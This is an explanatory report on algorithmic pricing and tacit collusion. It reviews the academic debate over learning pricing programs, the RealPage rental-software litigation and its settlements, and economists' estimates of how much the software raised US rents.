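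Even if Schwalbe's conclusion was correct in 2018, it could be wrong a few years later. It also depends on how closely programs behave like the people in laboratory experiments. A program can play far more rounds than a volunteer, which may help it find an arrangement by trial and error, but it has not been told that there is one to find.

The most technical case came from Ashwin Ittoo, who works on information systems, and Nicolas Petit, a law professor, both at the University of Liège. Ittoo and Petit, in *Algorithmic Pricing Agents and Tacit Collusion*, examined Q-learning, a common method for learning by trial and error. The program keeps a table with a score, Q(*s*, *a*), for charging price *a* in situation *s*. After each attempt, it replaces the old score with

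(1 − α) × Q(*s*, *a*) + α × (*r* + β × the best score available in the next situation),

where *r* is the profit it has just made, α sets how much it learns from one attempt, and β is its discount factor. Say that α is 0.1 and β is 0.9, the old score is 50, the profit is 6 and the best next score is 60. The new score is 45 + 0.1 × (6 + 54), or 51. The program usually charges the price with the highest score, but sometimes tries another to see what happens.

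In theory, a program like this will find the best policy if the market around it does not change, but a rival that is also learning changes the market. A score learned last week may be based on behaviour that the rival has since changed, and each program's experiments interfere with the other's learning. Ittoo and Petit wrote that the basic version of the method "breaks down" in these circumstances.

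That goes further than their argument supports. When several programs learn at once, the proof that a program will find the best policy no longer holds, but the program may still find a profitable one. Ittoo and Petit cite a 2008 experiment in which Q-learning programs reached a collusive outcome in a simulated market, but they discounted it because a later study had found such results fragile. That study tested a simpler rule, reversing direction when profits fall, so it is weak evidence about Q-learning.

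More elaborate versions of the method keep a table of scores for every competitor. With *n* firms, *A* possible prices and *m* situations, each program needs *n* × *m* × *Aⁿ* entries. With 100 possible prices, that is 20,000 entries per situation for two firms and 6 trillion for six. The program also needs data on its rivals' profits, which are normally private. Programmers could design it to aim for an outcome that no firm would want to leave, but there may be many such outcomes, and firms that agreed on one would be breaking the law.

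These are serious obstacles to programs that model every rival in detail, but collusion may not require such programs. Ittoo and Petit acknowledged that a firm might only need to know how its rivals react, and that simple software can monitor their prices. But they argued that personalised prices and sales between businesses would often be hidden from it. They also thought that newer programs, which use neural networks, might remove some of the obstacles, and called this an open research question.

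They also offered some evidence from real markets, where airlines and electricity companies had used pricing algorithms for years while their prices steadily declined over the long term. This shows that the software did not prevent prices from falling, but judging its effect would require knowing how far they would have fallen without it.

Ittoo and Petit had a better objection to the academics' petrol evidence from Chile, Germany and Australia. They argued that the conditions for tacit collusion already existed there and that people were setting the prices. In their view, online prices had only removed "the last obstacle", so the technology was perhaps not even a significant cause. But removing the last obstacle can make collusion possible, and the CMA was concerned that software might do this.

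### Ezrachi and Stucke's reply

Ezrachi and Stucke first answered the sceptics with a legal argument. If three or more sellers had to communicate to collude, they argued, courts should treat parallel high prices as evidence of secret talks. US and European courts instead accept that rivals in a concentrated market may have coordinated without communicating. Richard Posner, a US appeals judge, wrote in 1969 that firms were unlikely to keep prices above cost for long without some explicit communication, but in a 2015 case about text message prices he accepted that they might do so independently.

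This is a difficulty for the sceptics, but it does not prove them wrong. Judges decide what plaintiffs have to prove, and they may tolerate parallel pricing because they cannot tell which firms have talked to each other. The case law is therefore weak evidence of how often firms coordinate without talking.

The evidence from Germany is stronger. Five oil companies sold about 65% of the country's fuel outside the motorways. Station operators monitored prices by driving past their rivals several times a day. When Aral started a round of increases, Shell followed exactly three hours later in 90% of cases. The government then published every station's prices in real time to help customers find cheap fuel. Petrol prices rose by about 1.2 to 3.3 euro cents per litre relative to a control group, and diesel prices by about 2 cents.

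Publishing the five companies' prices raised them further, which should not have happened if the companies could only have coordinated through secret talks. This is good evidence against the claim that groups of more than two cannot coordinate tacitly. But the companies had years of experience of following each other, so the study does not show that programs without such a history could begin to coordinate. Ezrachi and Stucke similarly argued that volunteers in the laboratory experiments, who meet for a few hours, have no time to develop the awareness that rivals acquire over years.

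They also cited experiments with software. In one, a person and a program designed to push its opponent towards collusion chose their output for 600 rounds. The pair reached almost full collusion after about 400 rounds, while pairs of people took about 800. This result bears little on the main dispute, because the sceptics already accepted that two sellers might collude.

The early results from Emilio Calvano and three other economists were more relevant. In their simulated market, two Q-learning programs colluded in more than 60% of cases, and the economists also reported collusion with three. When they forced one of two programs to cut its price, the other reacted, and then both returned to the high price. Ittoo and Petit had expected Q-learning to break down. But the CMA's objections about changing markets and programs that differ from one another still applied, and Ezrachi and Stucke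 called the research early.

Ezrachi and Stucke also made an argument that did not depend on machine learning. If learning programs could not coordinate and started price wars, firms with comfortable margins would not use them and would keep simple programs that follow rivals' price increases and match their cuts. Ezrachi and Stucke had found online vendors who promised to end price wars, but none who promised to win one.

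The weakness of the predictable agent scenario is that each firm chooses its own software, and one firm may expect to gain from a program that undercuts the others. But even if Schwalbe was right about self-learning programs, that would not rule out this scenario. Ezrachi and Stucke wanted agencies to examine mergers more closely for this risk, including those that reduce a market from four firms to three or perhaps from five to four.

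### What companies heard

The Business and Industry Advisory Committee (BIAC), which represents business at the OECD, accepted in its 2017 note that data about competitors might soften price competition in some settings. But it said that economists agreed on the conditions that tacit collusion requires, and that markets rarely meet them. It supported further monitoring and opposed any regulation of pricing algorithms.

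BIAC particularly objected to making firms publish their algorithms. It argued that there was too little evidence that algorithms contributed much to collusion, that a general duty to publish would cover many useful programs, and that it would in effect force firms to license their know-how. There was indeed little evidence in 2017. Ezrachi and Stucke did not expect the problem in most markets either, but a few affected markets could still matter a great deal if they included petrol or housing.

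Some lawyers were more dismissive. Klein's *Misunderstanding Algorithmic Collusion* (2020) quotes Petit, who in 2017 described the subject as the closest competition law had come to science fiction, and Thibault Schrepel, another legal scholar, who in 2020 called it "fundamentally unimportant". Petit's paper with Ittoo was more cautious and accepted that regulators might be right to be vigilant.

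Business advisers had reason to take algorithmic collusion seriously whether or not the software worked, because regulators were asking about it. In Frontier Economics' *Algorithms and Price Collusion* (2018), an interview for business readers, Foster responded to the suggestion that the idea sounded far-fetched by saying that "some pretty serious people" had been talking about it. The law firm Hogan Lovells wrote the following month that price algorithms were the "talk of the town" among European competition lawyers, citing German and Austrian enquiries into airline fares and a joint project by the French and German authorities.

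Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, was also considering tougher rules. Under one, prices would be presumed excessive once an authority found that firms had used algorithms to collude. Another would extend liability to the IT companies that design the algorithms.

The US agencies' statements gave a company choosing pricing software in 2018 clear advice on some points. The company should not discuss the software with competitors or give a vendor confidential information that the vendor would use to set everyone's prices. It could watch rivals' public prices and respond as quickly as it liked. The statements were much less clear about whether it could sign up with a vendor it knew already worked for its competitors, hoping that prices would rise.

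## The RealPage rental software litigation

The CMA's economists had ranked the hub-and-spoke scenario as the most immediate risk, and the largest test of that scenario involved American apartments. RealPage, a Texas company, sold software that recommended rents to landlords. Many of its clients competed for the same tenants, and the software used private data from all of them. RealPage's role was close to that of Ohlhausen's "guy named Bob", who collects confidential information from a whole market and then tells everyone how to price.

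Most of the public detail comes from the Justice Department's amended complaint of January 2025, published in the Federal Register as *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025). The department's lawyers quoted RealPage's documents and testimony from landlords' staff, but they chose which passages to quote, and RealPage denies breaking the law.

Jeffrey Roper was one of the program's main architects. According to ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, he had run revenue management at Alaska Airlines when airlines were passing planned fares to each other through shared software. Alaska was one of eight airlines that settled with the Justice Department over the practice. RealPage hired Roper in 2004 to improve a rent program it had bought from Camden, a large landlord. He decided that he needed far more data and built a data warehouse that collected records from clients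 of RealPage's other products.

### How the program recommended a rent

RealPage called this program YieldStar. Its successor, AI Revenue Management (AIRM), arrived in 2020 and used much of the same code. Together they covered buildings with about 3 million apartments. Every night RealPage collected data on each client's leases, including the rent after any discount, the length of the lease and the apartment's features, as well as the number of people who had visited or applied. Competitors can see advertised rents but not most of this data, and landlords don't publish renewal rents.

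Landlords who used RealPage's other products to run their buildings, or to compare them with the market, also agreed to share their data. That brought the total to more than 16 million apartments. RealPage also called landlords more than 50,000 times a month to ask about rents, discounts and occupancy.

AIRM learned from this data how supply and demand for apartments behave, and RealPage retrained it three or four times a year. Every night, AIRM or YieldStar calculated a rent for each floor plan, a group of similar units in one building, such as its one-bedroom flats. It compared the building with its peers, nearby buildings with similar flats and rents. It also checked whether leasing was keeping pace with the forecast. If not, it used the peers' leases to estimate how many tenants the building would gain or lose at each rent, and recommended a change. Even if leasing was on track, it could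 recommend an increase because the peers' rents had risen.

Suppose a building needs ten new tenants this month, and the program estimates that eight would sign at $2,000 a month and ten at $1,900. The higher rent would bring in $16,000 a month and the lower one $19,000, so the landlord should cut the rent. Competitors' private data may make this estimate more accurate and the landlord more confident about charging a high rent, but the calculation still maximises one landlord's income.

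The program's extra rules, which RealPage called guardrails, are harder to explain in the same way. The program never recommended a rent below a smoothed version of the lowest rent among the peers. If that floor was $1,950, the building would sign nine tenants for $17,550 a month, $1,450 less than it could have earned by undercutting everyone. When the program could not reach its target number of leases, it lowered the target instead of the rent, and landlords could not turn this rule off.

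If all the peers used the program, it would never advise any of them to charge less than the cheapest. RealPage based this floor on competitors' confidential rents. A cautious designer might want a floor to guard against a bad forecast, but could have based it on the building's own past rents.

Other guardrails also favoured high rents. Once a building reached its occupancy target, the program treated the floor plan as sold out and recommended the highest rent among the building's peers. Before 2022, it aimed for 95% of the building's own highest recent rent. A rule called the governor generally let increases through, but substituted the recent average rent when the program calculated that a lower rent was best.

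After the property manager set a rent for the floor plan, the program turned it into a price for each flat, start date and lease length. It raised the price of leases ending when many others did, so the landlord would not have too many flats to fill at once. With a setting called market seasonality, it counted competitors' expiring leases too. One of the largest US landlords used this setting at 98% of its properties. The adjustment could only raise a price, and it applied even if the manager had rejected the recommended rent.

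### Accepting and overriding

The property manager was supposed to accept the recommended rent, keep the previous day's rent, or enter a different one by 9:30 each morning. The manager could accept recommendations for many floor plans at once, but had to decline them one at a time, with a written business reason for each. The reason usually went to a RealPage pricing adviser. If the adviser disagreed with it, the question went to the manager's boss.

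Landlords could also set the program to apply its recommendations automatically. By default, this setting approved changes of up to 3% a day and 8% a week. RealPage trained its advisers to persuade reluctant clients to switch the setting on with limits of 0%, so that it approved no changes. The advisers then only had to persuade those clients to raise the limits.

Former RealPage employees told ProPublica that landlords adopted as many as 90% of the recommendations, and one former executive said that property staff objected to about 10% to 20%. The complaint gives lower figures for new leases from January 2017 to June 2023. RealPage counted a recommendation as accepted if the final rent was within 1% of it, and by that definition landlords accepted 40% to 50%. Nearly 60% of final rents were within 2.5% of the recommendation, and more than 85% were within 5%.

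The wider bands are weak evidence of the program's influence, though the department offered them as proof. If the recommendation is $2,000, the 5% band runs from $1,900 to $2,100, and a manager who ignored the program and kept the previous day's rent would usually fall within it. The 1% band, by contrast, can miss the program's influence. A manager who raised a $2,000 rent by $30 when the program suggested $60 would count as rejecting the advice.

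The CMA had doubted that shared software could produce collusion by itself, because each client could still undercut the rest. RealPage's clients could also undercut each other, and they often set rents at least slightly different from the recommended ones. The review system made it harder for property managers to cut rents on impulse, but landlords still made the final decision.

### Apartments are not petrol

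Apartments lack most of the features that made Ohlhausen's desert town prone to high prices. They differ in size, age and view, a large city has many landlords, and landlords can't see what their competitors' tenants actually pay. Ezrachi and Stucke had expected software to extend tacit collusion to markets with perhaps five or six big sellers of similar products. Their warning about shared vendors concerned markets that were already susceptible to collusion.

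The department argued that RealPage supplied some of the missing features. The program compared each flat only with others that had the same number of bedrooms. RealPage also told landlords to use standard names for amenities, so that it could put a market value on each one. The pooled data let the program respond to rents that landlords could not see.

The department also argued that renters choose within a neighbourhood, where there are fewer landlords. It counted 595 zip codes that each had at least 1,000 apartments in larger buildings and where five or fewer landlords managed more than half of those apartments. ProPublica found that ten firms managed 70% of about 9,000 apartments in one Seattle zip code, and that all ten used RealPage's software in at least some buildings.

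These figures show that some neighbourhood rental markets are concentrated, but renters can look in other zip codes, and ten firms are far more than three petrol stations. Firms may also use the software in only some of their buildings. Ric Campo, Camden's chief executive, told ProPublica that the market in Houston, the company's home city, was so big and diverse that price fixing would be hard to argue. Economists have since tried to measure whether the software raised rents anyway. If it did, even the worried academics underestimated the range of markets at risk.

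### The merger that went through

In 2017 the US agencies said that they would deal with coordination that involved no agreement mainly by reviewing mergers. At the time, the Justice Department was already reviewing RealPage's purchase of Lease Rent Options (LRO), its largest competitor in rent-setting software. RealPage had announced the $300 million deal in February. The companies expected to finish by the middle of the year, but the review delayed them (HousingWire, *RealPage completes $300 million acquisition of Lease Rent Options*). RealPage announced on 28 November that the department had cleared the purchase (Hu 2017, *DOJ Clears RealPage's $300M Rent-Pricing Provider Deal*).

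Each company's software priced about 1.5 million apartments, so the purchase doubled RealPage's total. Steve Winn, then RealPage's chief executive, told investors that the resulting concentration was too low to worry the department. He said RealPage's biggest competition was landlords who set rents by hand or with their own systems.

LRO also got competitors' rents differently. Its users typed them in, taking them from websites or asking the competitors directly. Donald Davidoff, LRO's main developer, told ProPublica that he had used public market data to avoid any suspicion of collusion. According to the complaint, a RealPage training deck from 2018 told LRO clients that the company couldn't fill in other LRO users' rents because that might be illegal price collusion. RealPage planned to retire LRO by the end of 2024 and wanted its clients to move to AIRM, which pooled their data automatically.

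A paralegal who had worked on the review told ProPublica that it focused on the effect on other software makers. The staff talked to them and to large rental companies, but not to renters. Another source said that some career staff had been concerned and that political appointees had decided not to go to court. According to this source, the head of the antitrust division was trying to save resources for a lawsuit against AT&T's purchase of Time Warner, and RealPage was smaller then.

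Both sources were anonymous, and the department did not comment. It cleared the merger by choosing not to sue, which was not a finding that the software was harmless, though RealPage later cited the decision in its defence. The review was still an early chance to look for the danger that the agencies had assigned to merger control. If the paralegal was right, the staff asked whether the merger would hurt other vendors but not whether a shared vendor would hurt tenants.

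### How the case came to light

In October 2022 ProPublica published the investigation that started the litigation. Much of its evidence was already public. RealPage promised on its website that YieldStar could help landlords beat the market by 3% to 7%. At a conference in 2021, a RealPage executive had said that the software was driving rent increases of up to 14.5%. On an earnings call in 2017, Winn had described a landlord that used to aim for occupancy of 97% or 98%. With YieldStar it accepted 95%, charged more and increased its revenue by 3% to 4%.

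Ohlhausen had expected the leniency programme to keep exposing cartels that used software. The poster cartel in Britain came to light because one member knew it had something to hide and confessed. Nobody confessed in the RealPage case, and it is hard to see why anyone would have, since the landlords were paying for a product whose maker advertised the results and said that it used the data lawfully.

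Stucke told ProPublica that an agreement among competitors to use the same algorithm to stabilise prices would be illegal per se, but that the question would be more complex if they had only shared information. The reporters also quoted Ohlhausen's Bob test, though she declined to comment on RealPage. Stucke and Ohlhausen, whose forecasts had disagreed in 2017, thus supplied the standards for judging the first big case.

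Renters filed three lawsuits within about six weeks, and the Justice Department opened an investigation. RealPage said that its program gave more weight to a building's own supply and demand than to competitors' rents. It argued that the risk of collusion was greater when landlords set rents by hand, because they phoned each other for information.

### The Tennessee ruling

More than 30 suits became a single class action in Nashville against RealPage and about 50 large owners and managers of apartments. Unlike the poster sellers, who had promised to match prices, the landlords had not promised each other any particular rent, and they could reject the software's recommendations. The court therefore had to decide whether to treat the case as price fixing or weigh the actual harm.

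In his *Memorandum Opinion* of 28 December 2023, Judge Waverly Crenshaw of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee refused to apply the per se rule but let the main claim go ahead under the rule of reason. He rejected the defendants' argument that the renters' claims of higher rents were vague and conclusory, according to Bisnow's *Judge Rejects RealPage’s Motion To Dismiss Rent-Fixing Lawsuit*. He also kept Thoma Bravo, the private equity firm that owned RealPage, in the case.

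Without the per se rule, the renters would have to prove harm in particular markets, which could be hard. Crenshaw dismissed a related suit over rents in student housing, for example. Mondaq (2024) reports that the students had relied mostly on the defendants' statements about revenue, and the judge did not think these showed that the defendants had power over prices in each regional market.

The ruling resolves part of the question that Ohlhausen's Bob test left open. The court was willing to hear a claim that rivals had broken the law by sharing a vendor, but it would not condemn the arrangement without evidence of its effects. One judge made this decision before any trial, and courts have dealt differently with shared hotel software and with Yardi, another rental program.

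### The Justice Department's theories

In August 2024 the Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage in North Carolina. In January 2025 they added six landlords as defendants, who together managed more than 1.3 million apartments, and two more states joined the suit. The department also ran a criminal investigation, which it closed without charges, and RealPage said it had never been a target, according to PYMNTS.

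The civil complaint made two claims under section 1 of the Sherman Act, which covers agreements. The department alleged that landlords had agreed with RealPage to share confidential data for use in pricing their competitors' flats. It also alleged that they had agreed to use the program as RealPage designed it, and so to align their rents. Under section 2, which covers monopolies, the department accused RealPage of using the data to shut out other software vendors. RealPage estimated its share of the market for rent-setting software at 80% or more.

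The law firm Clifford Chance (2024) noted that the department had not alleged per se price fixing and suggested that it may have been reacting to the Tennessee ruling. This choice gave the department less need to prove an agreement among the landlords themselves, because it could argue that the agreements each landlord had with RealPage did more harm than good.

Clifford Chance reported that many lawyers found the monopoly claim self-defeating, but Brunton (2025) argued in *Tackling Algorithmic Collusion Without Reinventing the Wheel* that monopoly law fits shared algorithms better than cartel law, because it doesn't require an agreement between competitors. However, the claim mainly protects other software vendors. A market with ten vendors, each pooling its own clients' confidential data, would be less of a monopoly but might not be much better for tenants.

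Much of the department's complaint concerns landlords talking to each other. Brunton, by contrast, described the case as one in which a single algorithm can move a whole market even though competitors neither communicate nor intend to coordinate.

In January 2018 Greystar, the country's largest property manager, told a competitor which automatic acceptance limits it used in YieldStar. In September 2020 managers at Camden and LivCor, another landlord, compared their renewal increases, and Camden then raised its cap to achieve the same gains. In Minnesota, a manager replied "That's a new one!" when a property manager at a competing firm refused to share information fully because of price-fixing laws.

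RealPage hosted some of these conversations. At an online meeting of YieldStar users in May 2021, people from 15 landlords spent about 15 minutes typing their plans for renewals and discounts into the chat. Most were raising rents and cutting discounts. One asked, "Are we deciding as a group to remove hesitation?" and added a smiley face. In late 2022, after the press reports, RealPage began to warn users against discussing such subjects.

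Sceptics could fairly point out that much of this evidence is the kind lawyers have always looked for. It also makes the case a poor test of whether software can coordinate rivals who never speak, because any rise in rents may have come from the program or from managers talking to each other. The department argued that the software and the conversations made each other more effective.

### What RealPage agreed to change

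RealPage and the Justice Department filed a proposed settlement on 24 November 2025. As the department explained to the court (Justice Department, 2025), the main terms set separate rules for data used at runtime, when the software recommends rents for a particular building. Under these terms, the software may no longer use competitors' private data at runtime, with narrow exceptions, so it has to rely on the landlord's own records and public information.

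RealPage may still use competitors' private data to train the models that predict supply and demand, but the data must be at least 12 months old and cannot come from a lease that is still running. Apartment leases usually last a year, so most data that old comes from expired leases and can be used. According to the law firm Reed Smith, some of the models are also barred from estimating effects for any area smaller than a state. Those models therefore can't use the private data to learn how one neighbourhood behaves.

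According to the Justice Department, RealPage must also remove or redesign the features that limited rent cuts or aligned competitors' prices. It must stop its market surveys, keep pricing strategy out of its user meetings, accept a monitor, and help the government with its case against the landlords. The terms last seven years, though the government can end them after four.

The RealPage terms are a version of Harrington's remedy, a court order to remove collusive rules from a firm's software. But RealPage accepted the terms in a negotiation, and the government had alleged agreements to share data, so the terms do not show that a court could impose the same requirements on firms that had separately bought software and used it with public prices.

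Under the settlement, RealPage may still give competing landlords a common program trained on old data from all of them. Federal law allowed the public to comment before a judge ruled on the deal, and the American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) asked the department how the terms would stop RealPage from setting common pricing rules. The institute campaigns for strong competition enforcement, but its question was reasonable because the department had itself alleged that rents converge when every client's program reacts to the market in the same way. Old data and statewide estimates should weaken this effect but probably won't remove it.

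RealPage settled the Justice Department's antitrust suit without paying a penalty or admitting wrongdoing, and it had already made some of the changes it agreed to, according to The Real Deal's *RealPage settles DOJ antitrust suit* (2025). Its lawyer, Stephen Weissman, told ProPublica that the company's use of data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies.

### Who paid

The landlords have paid most of the settlement money. On 15 October 2026 the Tennessee court gave final approval to the settlements for renters (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). They total $359,925,000, according to the official settlement website (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*). The companies that settled include Greystar, Camden and Equity Residential, but RealPage is not on the list.

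Anyone who rented a flat in a building licensed to use RealPage's pricing software between 18 October 2018 and 21 November 2025 can claim a share of the settlement fund. A RealPage salesperson said in 2023 that the software covered about 4.8 million apartments. On that figure, the fund comes to about $75 per apartment for the seven years, before legal costs. This amount is not an estimate of the harm, because the settlement also reflects each side's risk of losing at trial. The landlords denied wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right.

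Several landlords also settled with the federal government, mostly by agreeing to change how they set rents. Cortland agreed to stop using outside rent-setting software or accept a monitor (Federal Register, 2025). Greystar agreed not to use rent-setting software that relies on competitors' sensitive data. LivCor settled in December 2025 and later agreed to pay nine states $7 million in penalties (Law360, *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*). Willow Bridge, another of the six landlords, has also settled.

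The states are still pursuing their claims against RealPage. RealPage argued that its federal settlement had made those claims moot, and the states asked the North Carolina court to reject that argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. Some states and cities have also passed laws against rent-setting software.

The District of Columbia is suing RealPage and several landlords in a separate case in its own court. A jury trial was set for 29 March 2027, but the judge has cancelled that date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*. As of early December 2026, no court had ruled after a trial on whether RealPage or any of its clients had broken the law.

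## Estimates of what the software did to rents

Most of the evidence on whether RealPage's software raised rents comes from economists. They can't just compare buildings that use it with buildings that don't, because users tend to run newer, more luxurious buildings that would charge more anyway. A program that only helped landlords notice rising demand sooner would also raise rents in a growing city, without weakening competition.

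*Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2026), by Sophie Calder-Wang of the Wharton School and Gi Heung Kim of Boston College, is the most careful attempt to deal with both problems. Calder-Wang and Kim used yearly asking rents and occupancy for 37,216 buildings in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. They worked out which management companies had adopted pricing software, and when, from archived conference surveys, press releases and social media. By 2019 about a quarter of the buildings, with a third of the apartments, used such software. Nearly all of these buildings used YieldStar or LRO, which belonged to rival companies until December 2017.

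### Faster response or coordination

Calder-Wang and Kim separate two effects. Under responsive pricing, the software notices a change in demand before a manager would and adjusts the rent. Under coordination, it recommends the rents that maximise its users' combined profit, as if one landlord owned all their buildings. The two effects predict different patterns:

| Comparison | Responsive pricing | Coordination |
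|---|---|---|
| Users against non-users, weak market | Lower rents, higher occupancy | Higher rents, lower occupancy |
| Users against non-users, strong market | Higher rents, lower occupancy | Higher rents, lower occupancy |
| Users with more fellow users nearby | Rents and occupancy move together | Higher rents, lower occupancy |

Comparing landlords who used the software with those who didn't can separate the effects of responsive pricing and coordination only in a weak market, when responsive pricing lowers rents and coordination keeps them up. In 2009, the worst year of the recession, users charged about 3.7% less than non-users with buildings of similar quality in the same city. Their occupancy was about 0.4 percentage points higher, though that difference could be chance. The 2009 rents are good evidence that the software made pricing more responsive. From 2015 to 2017, users charged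 about 2.5% more and had occupancy about 0.7 points lower, which is consistent with both responsive pricing and coordination.

Comparing neighbourhoods is more informative about coordination. If more buildings respond quickly to a boom, fewer are left charging too little, so the users' rents and occupancy should both rise. In a slump, both should fall. Calder-Wang and Kim instead found that rents and occupancy moved in opposite directions. When YieldStar's share of the apartments in a census tract (an area of a few thousand people) was ten percentage points higher, YieldStar buildings there charged about 0.4% more and had occupancy 0.4 percentage points lower. For LRO, the figures were 0.7% and 0.6 percentage points. Rents in buildings using either program did not respond noticeably to the other program's share of the tract.

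Strong local demand would not explain higher rents alongside lower occupancy, because it should raise both. Higher running costs in the same neighbourhoods might explain the pattern. When Calder-Wang and Kim compared buildings only within the same submarket (a city has about a dozen), the estimated rent increase associated with YieldStar halved and was no longer statistically significant, although the fall in occupancy remained.

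### The test for joint profits

To deal with costs, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how renters choose between apartments in ten cities, including Atlanta, Dallas and Seattle. This shows how many tenants a building loses when it raises its rent, and where they go. Take two buildings, *j* and *k*, that use the same program and have different owners. If *D* is the number of apartments let, *p* the rent and *c* the cost of letting one more, the most profitable rent for building *j* satisfies

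*D*ⱼ + (*p*ⱼ − *c*ⱼ) × ∂*D*ⱼ/∂*p*ⱼ + τ × (*p*ₖ − *c*ₖ) × ∂*D*ₖ/∂*p*ⱼ = 0.

The first two terms are the ordinary trade-off between charging more and losing tenants. The third is the profit that building *k* makes from tenants who leave building *j*. An independent landlord ignores this profit (τ = 0), while landlords who maximise their joint profit count it in full (τ = 1).

Suppose a building lets 100 apartments at $1,600 and loses 0.2 tenants for each extra dollar of rent. If it ignores its rivals, its best markup over cost is 100 ÷ 0.2, or $500. Suppose also that 5% of the tenants who leave move to a building with the same software and the same markup. If the two buildings coordinate, they keep those tenants and lose only 0.19 for each extra dollar, so the best markup rises to 100 ÷ 0.19, or about $526.

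Nobody outside the company sees the landlord's true cost, so the test infers it from the rent. A rent of $1,600 implies a cost of $1,100 if the building competes and $1,074 if it coordinates. The number of similar buildings nearby should affect a building's markup but not its true cost. If the costs implied by the competitive model vary with the number of close rivals, they probably include part of the markup. The test compares the two models to find which one's implied costs vary less with the number of close rivals.

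For 2009 to 2017, the test favoured joint profit maximisation by users of the same program over competition between them. The test statistic was above 2.2 for both YieldStar and LRO, where 1.96 is the usual threshold for significance. There was no significant evidence of coordination between users of the two programs. For 2018 and 2019, after RealPage had bought LRO, the test could not distinguish full coordination among all the users from competition, though it did favour partial coordination.

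Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination raised the markup by $24.90 per apartment per month in 2019, or 1.4% of the average rent of $1,798. The increase was $13.60 in 2009, when fewer buildings used the software. They multiply the 2019 figure by 4.2 million apartments nationwide and report a total of $1.5 billion a year, but that calculation gives about $1.25 billion. If the markup had stayed at $25, it would have cost about $2,100 per apartment over the seven years that the renters' settlements cover, compared with about $75 per apartment in the settlement fund.

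They stress that they "do not detect the 'act' of coordination" and cannot judge whether anyone broke the law. The test shows only that rents look more like those of landlords maximising joint profit than like those of landlords competing. They had no access to the software, and they list several ways such rents could arise without anyone intending it. For example, a program might estimate demand as if its client had no competitors. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) develops a theory of this kind of error and explores it with simulations of the Boston rental market.

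Conversations between landlords are another possible cause. YieldStar and LRO had separate user meetings, so if the meetings mattered as well as the software, one would expect coordination within each group of users but not between the two.

The data end in 2019, so they don't cover AIRM or the pandemic, and they record each building's manager only as of that year. Calder-Wang and Kim argue that not knowing the earlier managers makes coordination harder to detect, because they count some buildings as early users that were not.

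### The White House figure

The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, published a larger estimate in December 2024. Its *The cost of anticompetitive pricing algorithms in rental housing* (2024) estimated that renters in buildings with RealPage's software paid an average of $70 a month more because of coordination, or 4% of rent. The total for 2023 was $3.8 billion. Axios' *Landlords' expensive software drives up cost for Atlanta renters* (2024) reported a figure of $181 a month for Atlanta.

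The Council of Economic Advisers assumed coordination rather than testing for it, citing an earlier draft of Calder-Wang and Kim's paper as support, and then calculated what the coordination would cost. Its *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) gives the method, which relies on the elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the number of tenants when rent rises by 1%. The Council took two values from the draft, −4.79 for a single building and −1.93 for all apartments together. For the group of buildings using the same program, it interpolated linearly between the two values according to the program's share of the city's apartments.

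With a share of 20%, the group's elasticity is −4.79 + 0.2 × 2.86, or −4.22. A profit-maximising seller sets its markup, as a fraction of the price, at 1 divided by the size of the elasticity, so a rent of $1,800 implies a cost of about $1,373. An independent building with the same cost and an elasticity of −4.79 would charge about $1,736, so coordination adds about $64 to the rent.

This shortcut probably overstates the landlords' gain from coordinating. Using an elasticity of −4.22 instead of −4.79 amounts to assuming that 12% of departing tenants move to another building with the same program. In Calder-Wang and Kim's 2026 estimates, only 21% move to any other building in their data, and most of those buildings did not use the same program. That may explain much of the gap between $70 and $25. The shortcut is also sensitive to its inputs. Calder-Wang and Kim revised the two elasticities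 to −3.26 and −1.30 in 2026, which would raise the cost in the example from $64 to $109.

The Council called its total a lower bound because landlords without the software can also charge more when their rivals do. Calder-Wang and Kim call their total a lower bound for the same reason. RealPage said it was disappointed the Council had never contacted it, according to Axios' *Pricing software adds billions to rental costs, White House says* (2024).

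### The merger as an experiment

Another way to look for coordination is to study RealPage's purchase of LRO, which put two groups of competing landlords under one vendor without merging any landlords or adding new users. If sharing a vendor raises rents, they should have risen most where both LRO and RealPage's own software had many clients.

In *Investigation of Alleged ‘Algorithmic Collusion’ In Rental Housing*, a study from the University of California, Berkeley, Majidzadeh, Davies and colleagues (2025) used Zillow's rent index to estimate the merger's effect on rents. They compared each of six cities where the merged company had a large share with a weighted average of other cities that had followed a similar path before the merger. Rents in Phoenix rose by $56 to $104 a month relative to the comparison, depending on the method. Estimates for Atlanta ranged from a fall of $62 to a rise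 of $33, and no other city showed a consistent increase.

Calder-Wang and Kim also found no significant effect of the merger on rents or occupancy, across 666 submarkets. Neither result is strong evidence against coordination, because RealPage kept the two programs and their databases separate for years. The Berkeley analysis also replaced actual rents from 2020 to 2022 with forecasts from earlier data to remove the effect of the pandemic, so it could not detect any effect of the merger in those years.

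The Berkeley researchers also matched about 5,000 buildings that probably used RealPage with similar buildings that probably did not. The probable users charged $0.23 more per square foot per month, or about $200 a month for a 900-square-foot apartment. This difference is too large to take as the effect of the software, because the researchers matched buildings on size, age, height, occupancy and metropolitan area but not on quality or neighbourhood. Calder-Wang and Kim found that 68% of users' buildings were in the top quality class, against 35% of the others. Readers also cannot check the $0.23 estimate, because its appendix table repeats numbers from a different regression.

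*Measuring Racial Disparities in Rent Growth Under Algorithmic Landlord Concentration* (2026) links faster rent growth to the concentration of corporate landlords, especially in neighbourhoods where most residents belong to minorities. But it measures who owns the apartments, not which software the landlords use. It also describes a "well-supported consensus" that the software raises rents above competitive levels, which is too strong because there are only a handful of studies and they disagree about the size and cause of the effect.

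### The objections

RealPage says that landlords set their own rents and can ignore its recommendations. That matters in court, but Calder-Wang and Kim measured the rents that buildings asked for, not the rents the software recommended, so their results already account for recommendations that landlords rejected.

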